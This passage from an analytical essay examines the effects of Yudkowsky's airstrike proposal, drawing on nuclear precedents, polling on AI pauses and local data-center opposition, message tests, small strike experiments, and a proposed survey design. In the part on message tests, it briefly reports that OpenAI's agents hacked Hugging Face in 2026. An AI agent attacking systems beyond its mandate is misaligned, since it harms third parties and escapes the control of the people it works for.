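None of the six public proposals for restraint involves force, but they might have omitted it even if Yudkowsky had never written his article. Signature campaigns usually leave out penalties, and Amodei was addressing companies and governments that he hoped would cooperate. Some policy staff, however, did avoid the subject because they thought Yudkowsky's sentence had been a disaster.

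The discussion of strikes has older sources. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, but decided against it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, a year before Stokes's study. A specialist on China who starts to think of AGI as something like the bomb could get the idea of preventive strikes from this history, without reading it in a magazine article.

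Stokes made that comparison when he said that officials should learn about AI as their predecessors had learned about nuclear weapons. His earlier work includes studies of China's nuclear decisions. Schmidt had also compared AI to nuclear weapons before the TIME article, telling the Aspen Security Forum in July 2022 that the United States and China might need something like the nuclear agreements of the Cold War. MAIM develops that comparison, and its name is modeled on "mutual assured destruction".

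Hendrycks is the most likely link between Yudkowsky and the strategists. He was running the Center for AI Safety in March 2023, among people who argued about the airstrike sentence for months, so he almost certainly knew about it. He might have learned from the reaction that a threat of force needs intermediate steps and a respectable analogy. This is a guess, and it is just as possible that he and Schmidt began with nuclear deterrence and would have written the same thing without Yudkowsky. None of the three men behind MAIM appears to have said that the article prompted it.

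The sentence's influence is clearest in the coverage of Stokes. When Wilkins needed an earlier example of someone who would bomb data centers to stop powerful AI, he used Yudkowsky, whose sentence had become the standard example. A reader of Futurism could conclude that the two men wanted the same thing, but Stokes was asking how the United States might stay ahead of China, while Yudkowsky wanted both countries to stop.

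## What surveys and experiments show about public opinion

Most Americans want limits on AI, and many support a pause when pollsters ask about one. But no pollster appears to have shown people Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes or asked whether they knew of it. Polls can therefore describe the public that campaigners were trying to persuade, but they are poor evidence of how the sentence affected public opinion.

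### Support for a pause in 2023

Within weeks of the pause letter, the polling company YouGov asked Americans about a pause on some kinds of AI development, using three wordings. Depending on the wording, 58 to 61 percent supported a pause and 19 to 23 percent opposed it. In one version, respondents read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, which may have encouraged them to agree. In another, they read a brief case against a pause, and 60 percent still supported it.

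Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried a more neutral wording on 2,444 American adults in April 2023. It told them only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and added a short account of why others disagreed. It estimated that 51 percent of the public would support a pause and 25 percent would oppose one, with most of the rest neutral. Men were more likely than women to oppose a pause, but party affiliation made little difference.

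Those answers came two or three weeks after the TIME article, so the article hadn't turned the public as a whole against a pause. That rules out only a very large effect, which was always unlikely from one magazine article.

The support was also rather shallow. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 percent of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. When it asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI. Yudkowsky put AI ahead of nuclear war, so he was asking most readers to reverse their ranking of the two. Rethink Priorities thought more extreme positions might not appeal to many people, and worried that some respondents were making up opinions on the spot about a subject new to them.

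*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which put policy questions to 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. Sixty-three percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, 64 percent supported a global ban on data centers large enough to train such systems, and 69 percent supported a six-month pause. The data center ban is close to the one Yudkowsky wanted.

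These figures probably overstate firm support, because people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given in a survey. In the AIMS survey, 71 percent supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37 percent said they opposed it when asked about opposition instead. These add up to more than 100 percent, so the wording must account for some of the answers. Only 49 percent said AI was developing too fast, 20 points fewer than supported the six-month pause. The question about data centers also left out what would happen to a country that built one anyway.

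### The newest comparable polls

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has the newest comparable figures, from a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The Institute asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. One option was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. This is a conditional pause, though the Institute calls it an outright ban.

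Respondents preferred the pause to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the pause by 66 percent to 21. Campaigners and their opponents can each honestly quote the result that favors them, but a legislator is more likely to face the choice between a pause and safety standards, because few politicians now propose doing nothing.

The second pairing also has a weakness, because it described the standards as including guardrails that would stop AI from evading human control. Yudkowsky and MIRI think nobody knows how to build such guardrails for a superhuman system, so in their view the winning option included something that does not exist. Voters who agreed with them might have chosen differently. In a separate question, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Taken literally,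 that is also a pause, and far more people supported it than chose the ban over standards. But the question offered no competing policy and did not use the word "ban".

A recent Gallup survey, conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, found that 80 percent of American adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Nine percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

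*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in March and April 2025 for RAND, a research institute. On a ten-point scale, 78 percent rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI at six or higher. When respondents were asked whom they would trust to run such systems, their most common answer was "none of the above". Most of those who named an institution chose a partnership, either between several countries or between government and companies.

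In the same survey, 72 percent of respondents also rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more. People can want both international oversight and American leadership, but a worldwide halt would force them to choose. The RAND researchers deliberately did not ask what powers a regulator should have.

In the largest study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, participants repeatedly chose between two hypothetical policies whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected a policy's chance of being chosen. Policies that put safety first had a 12-point advantage over policies that put innovation first. This was about four times the advantage of government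 over private control, or of international over national rules.

The preference for international rules did not extend to the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a halt and that would lead the coalition under MIRI's November 2025 treaty. Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. People who prefer national rules may still accept a treaty, but these results suggest that advocates cannot rely on a general preference for international cooperation to win them over.

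### Opposition to data centers near home

In 2026 many more Americans began to oppose building data centers in their own communities. Most of the evidence suggests that this is a different opinion from support for halting AI.

The clearest comparison comes from two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61 percent of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent in February and March. Views of AI in general hardly changed. In the earlier survey, described in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 42 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, and 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate it. By summer the figures were 39 and 68 percent,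 and neither change was statistically significant.

How much people used AI was also almost unrelated to whether they opposed a data center nearby. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users. Yet 64 percent of the non-users and 60 percent of the heaviest users opposed a local data center. That gap would probably be much larger if fear of AI were the main reason for the opposition.

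Views of AI had been getting worse over a longer period, though. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a growing number of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives and in education. Both findings could be true if opinion worsened before the spring and then levelled off.

Estimates of local opposition to data centers vary widely. In May 2026, seven in ten adults told Gallup they did not want an AI data center near them, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The same month, the consultancy Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters and found that only 34 percent opposed a data center near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. Milltown surveyed more people in states with current projects, and Gallup asked specifically about AI, but it is unclear how much of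 the gap these differences explain. Polls that repeat a question are more useful here. Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* describes one by Heatmap Pro in which opposition rose from 42 to 71 percent in nine months.

Some people do object to data centers in general. *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026) reports that 48 percent thought building them was bad for the country and 22 percent thought it was good. Milltown found that 49 percent supported a moratorium on construction and 16 percent opposed one. Support for a moratorium is closer to support for halting AI than local opposition is, but a construction moratorium, like the Sanders bill, would let training continue in existing data centers. Axios suggests that voters may see a moratorium as a way to get answers about cost, water use and who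 benefits.

Many opponents also change their minds if the data center comes with rules. The AI Policy Institute found that 57 percent would ban a local data center when the alternative was one with no rules for AI, but 38 percent would when the alternative included safety requirements and job protections. Campaigners for a halt can probably find allies among these voters, but they would have to persuade many of them that good rules would not be enough.

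### Why a trend cannot settle the question

Polls from before and after March 2023 cannot separate the effect of the TIME article from that of GPT-4 and the pause letter, because there is no comparable group of Americans who lived through the other events but not the article's publication. The AIMS researchers asked the same questions in late 2021 and again in April and May 2023, and found more opposition to building AI with humanlike minds the second time, but ChatGPT had also come out in between.

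Even a perfect series of national polls could miss a large effect on the people who had heard of the sentence, if they were a small share of adults. Suppose that 5 percent of adults had heard of it and that it reduced their support for a pause by 20 points. Support among all adults would fall by 1 point (5 percent of 20). The Annenberg survey has a margin of error of 3.5 points and the AI Policy Institute's has one of 4.2, so neither could distinguish such a change from chance.

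No known survey has measured how many people that was, but one rough clue suggests the number was small. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google-style searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter and the extinction statement.

The other clue is that most people in Engagious' August 2026 focus groups had not heard that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, although the attack had been in the news for weeks (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

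If most people in those groups had missed a real attack by AI that summer, few Americans can have noticed one sentence in a magazine in 2023. Even five percent may be too high, though this is a guess. The share is surely much larger among people who work on AI policy, but public polls reach few of them. Some people may also have picked up the idea that those who fear AI want to bomb things, without having heard of the article it came from. A good survey would ask about both the idea and the article.

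### What message tests found

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas on a rating scale they can give every message a high score.

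Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. They think a message as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book may make people defensive.

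That explanation is plausible, but the test did not examine it. The test shows only which messages people preferred to others, so a message about extinction could come last and still persuade many people. None of the messages mentioned airstrikes, but the result suggests that Yudkowsky's article would have had difficulty persuading readers even without them, because it rested on the least popular of the six themes.

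Engagious, a research firm, found that an example could make the danger more believable. It tested messages on conservative and liberal men and women in late July 2026, and ran a second round with a revised script in August. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about the script from moment to moment. In July, they heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of the Hugging Face attack, and participants began to take the danger seriously, with many of them horrified.

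Engagious does not say how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. In August it also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have helped. The Hugging Face story probably made a difference, but for these reasons nobody can say how much.

The participants also raised the problem of enforcement themselves. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey new rules or that the government would enforce them competently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" This supports Yudkowsky's view that ordinary people will wonder how a ban could work and that an advocate needs an answer, but it doesn't show that they would like the answer to be airstrikes.

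One study came closer to testing MIRI's own message. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the case that advanced AI could kill everyone, then answered questions and objections for about 50 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI, if developed largely unimpeded, would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from about 50 to 70 percent. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

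Soares had a stake in the result, and the study had no control group. The audience was also unusual, since 93 percent already agreed before he spoke that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a July 2023 poll. Still, an hour of discussion is different from a one-line message, and the results suggest that interested newcomers can find the full argument persuasive. The survey had no questions about treaties, force or trust in Soares, so it cannot show whether his association with Yudkowsky's proposal made any difference.

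### Experiments with a military strike

In a few small experiments, researchers have asked people whether they would order an attack over AI. In one pilot, a researcher recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel for LessWrong readers. About half of them first imagined being president of the United States and learning that a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. In the scenario, China planned to give the AI control of Chinese systems, including the military, within days or weeks. The president's security advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike with "all available capabilities". In this group, 38 percent authorised the strike.

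That is probably about eight of the 21 people. With so few people, the true figure even among similar readers could easily be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. LessWrong readers have also thought far more about dangerous AI than most people, and many have read Yudkowsky, so their answers are a poor guide to what other people think.

The scenario is also very different from the one in TIME. There was no agreement for China to break or refuse to join. The danger was days away, whereas Yudkowsky's trigger was the construction of a GPU cluster. The advisers had already made up their minds, and participants could not try sanctions or a warning first. Someone who authorised this strike might well oppose bombing a half-built data center, and someone who refused might support a limited airstrike under a treaty.

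The researcher mainly wanted to know whether thinking about a crisis changes what people expect from diplomacy. Those who read the scenario put the chance that the United States and China would one day robustly pause AI development together at 19 percent, compared with 13 percent in the other group. They were also somewhat more optimistic about three other kinds of cooperation. Taken together, the differences were barely statistically significant. The pilot measured only what people expected, not whether they wanted a pause.

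A LessWrong user called mikko described two similar experiments on Americans, with 39 and 40 participants. One used a scenario in which the president had to decide whether to strike China after an AI breakthrough. The scenario had no significant effect on attitudes to cooperation. Ninety percent of conservatives and 20 percent of liberals authorised the strike, but both groups were about equally keen on international cooperation over AI.

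Each of those percentages comes from a small group, 40 participants at most. A gap that wide is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is very uncertain. If it holds up in a larger study, conservatives may mind talk of strikes on China less than liberals do. That would fit how security strategists discuss such strikes, as American self-defense against a rival. A halt would also bind the United States, which the experiment did not ask participants to accept.

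### Polls on enforcing an agreement

No published poll appears to have asked whether states should use armed force to uphold an agreement on AI. The closest question concerns a different technology, lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland asked 1,202 American adults about a treaty that would ban these weapons and have an international agency enforce the ban. Participants first considered arguments on both sides. Majorities found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including that it could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons anyway, but 74 percent still supported it, with no significant difference between the parties.

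This is mildly encouraging for advocates of a halt, because it shows that a treaty with an enforcement clause can keep public support even after people have heard about the danger of cheating. But an agency could enforce a ban through inspections and fines, so the result gives no reason to think that 74 percent would still support the treaty if it allowed airstrikes.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and came closer to the subject of military enforcement, with questions about conflict and red lines for AI. Among respondents who estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI and also gave the highest chance they would accept, 61 percent gave an estimate at or above their limit. In open-ended answers about gaps in the government's understanding, some stressed winning the competition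 and others wanted to move resources towards arms control.

The Future of Life Institute supported this survey, and the researchers recruited people through professional networks, so the sample may overrepresent people who already worry about AI. Even so, 87 percent of respondents had worked for the US government. People like these would advise on whether to enforce a halt, and many already think the risk is too high. But their answers about risk don't show whether talk of airstrikes would make them more or less likely to listen to an advocate.

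### An experiment that could measure the effect

Researchers could answer much of the question with an ordinary survey experiment. They would write a description of a treaty for a worldwide halt, attribute it to a named advocate, and show each person one of three versions at random:

- The version with no enforcement clause would describe only what the treaty prohibits.
- The sanctions version would add that members will cut off trade with a country that trains prohibited systems.
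- The airstrike version would add that members will be willing to destroy that country's data center by airstrike.

The versions would otherwise be identical, including the warning about extinction. All participants would then say whether they supported the treaty, whether they supported a six-month pause proposed by a different organisation, and how much they trusted the advocate. If people who read about airstrikes supported the treaty less than people who read no enforcement clause, mentioning airstrikes would have reduced support for the halt. If they supported the pause more, it would have gained more from seeming moderate by comparison than it lost from being associated with airstrikes, and the reverse if they supported it less. The sanctions version would show whether people object to airstrikes in particular or to any mention of punishment.

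The researchers should also ask whether people think the organisation proposing the pause also wants airstrikes. This would give the first real estimate of *p* in the earlier formula. They would have to ask it last, so that it didn't suggest the idea to people before they answered the other questions.

Lundgren and Tallberg's study is a partial model for future research, which could add enforcement as a fourth feature of the imaginary policies. But people in a conjoint experiment compare policies side by side, so they would see treaties with airstrikes next to treaties without them. That makes contrast more likely, for the same reason as in Simpson and colleagues' experiments. Showing each person only one version is closer to how someone would come across the TIME article.

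The experiment would need a lot of people, because the effect may be small. The number needed in each group, *n*, to compare two percentages is roughly:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who support the treaty in the two groups, and d is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. The value of z₁ depends on how much risk they will take of seeing a difference that isn't there. For the usual 5 percent level, it is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the study's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For 80 percent power, it is 0.842. If support is close to 50 percent in both groups, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25, so the square bracket comes to 0.5. To detect a difference of 5 points:

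n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,570

Three groups would therefore need about 4,710 people. The number rises quickly for smaller differences, because d is squared:

| Difference to detect | People per group | People in three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 390 | about 1,180 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 | about 4,710 |
| 3 points | about 4,360 | about 13,080 |
| 2 points | about 9,810 | about 29,440 |

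These numbers are for a single comparison between two groups. If the researchers compared all three pairs and kept the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, a standard correction would raise the sample needed to detect a 5-point difference to about 2,090 people per group, or nearly 6,300 in all.

A survey experiment could reasonably aim to detect a 5-point difference in support. When support is near 50 percent, that difference equals 0.1 standard deviations, somewhat less than the roughly 0.14 that moderates gained in Simpson and colleagues' experiments. A typical national poll of about 1,000 people, divided into three groups, could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Such a poll could find no effect even if the airstrike sentence reduced support for a halt by several points.

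The same design could test Alioto's claim that he would have accepted the phrase "sufficient enforcement". A fourth group would read the treaty with that phrase in place of the airstrikes, then say what they thought the phrase allowed. If they supported the treaty more than those who read about airstrikes, and still understood that it could mean bombing, the word "airstrike" would be the problem. If they supported it more only because they imagined fines, the softer wording would have hidden the policy from them, which Yudkowsky said he wanted to avoid.
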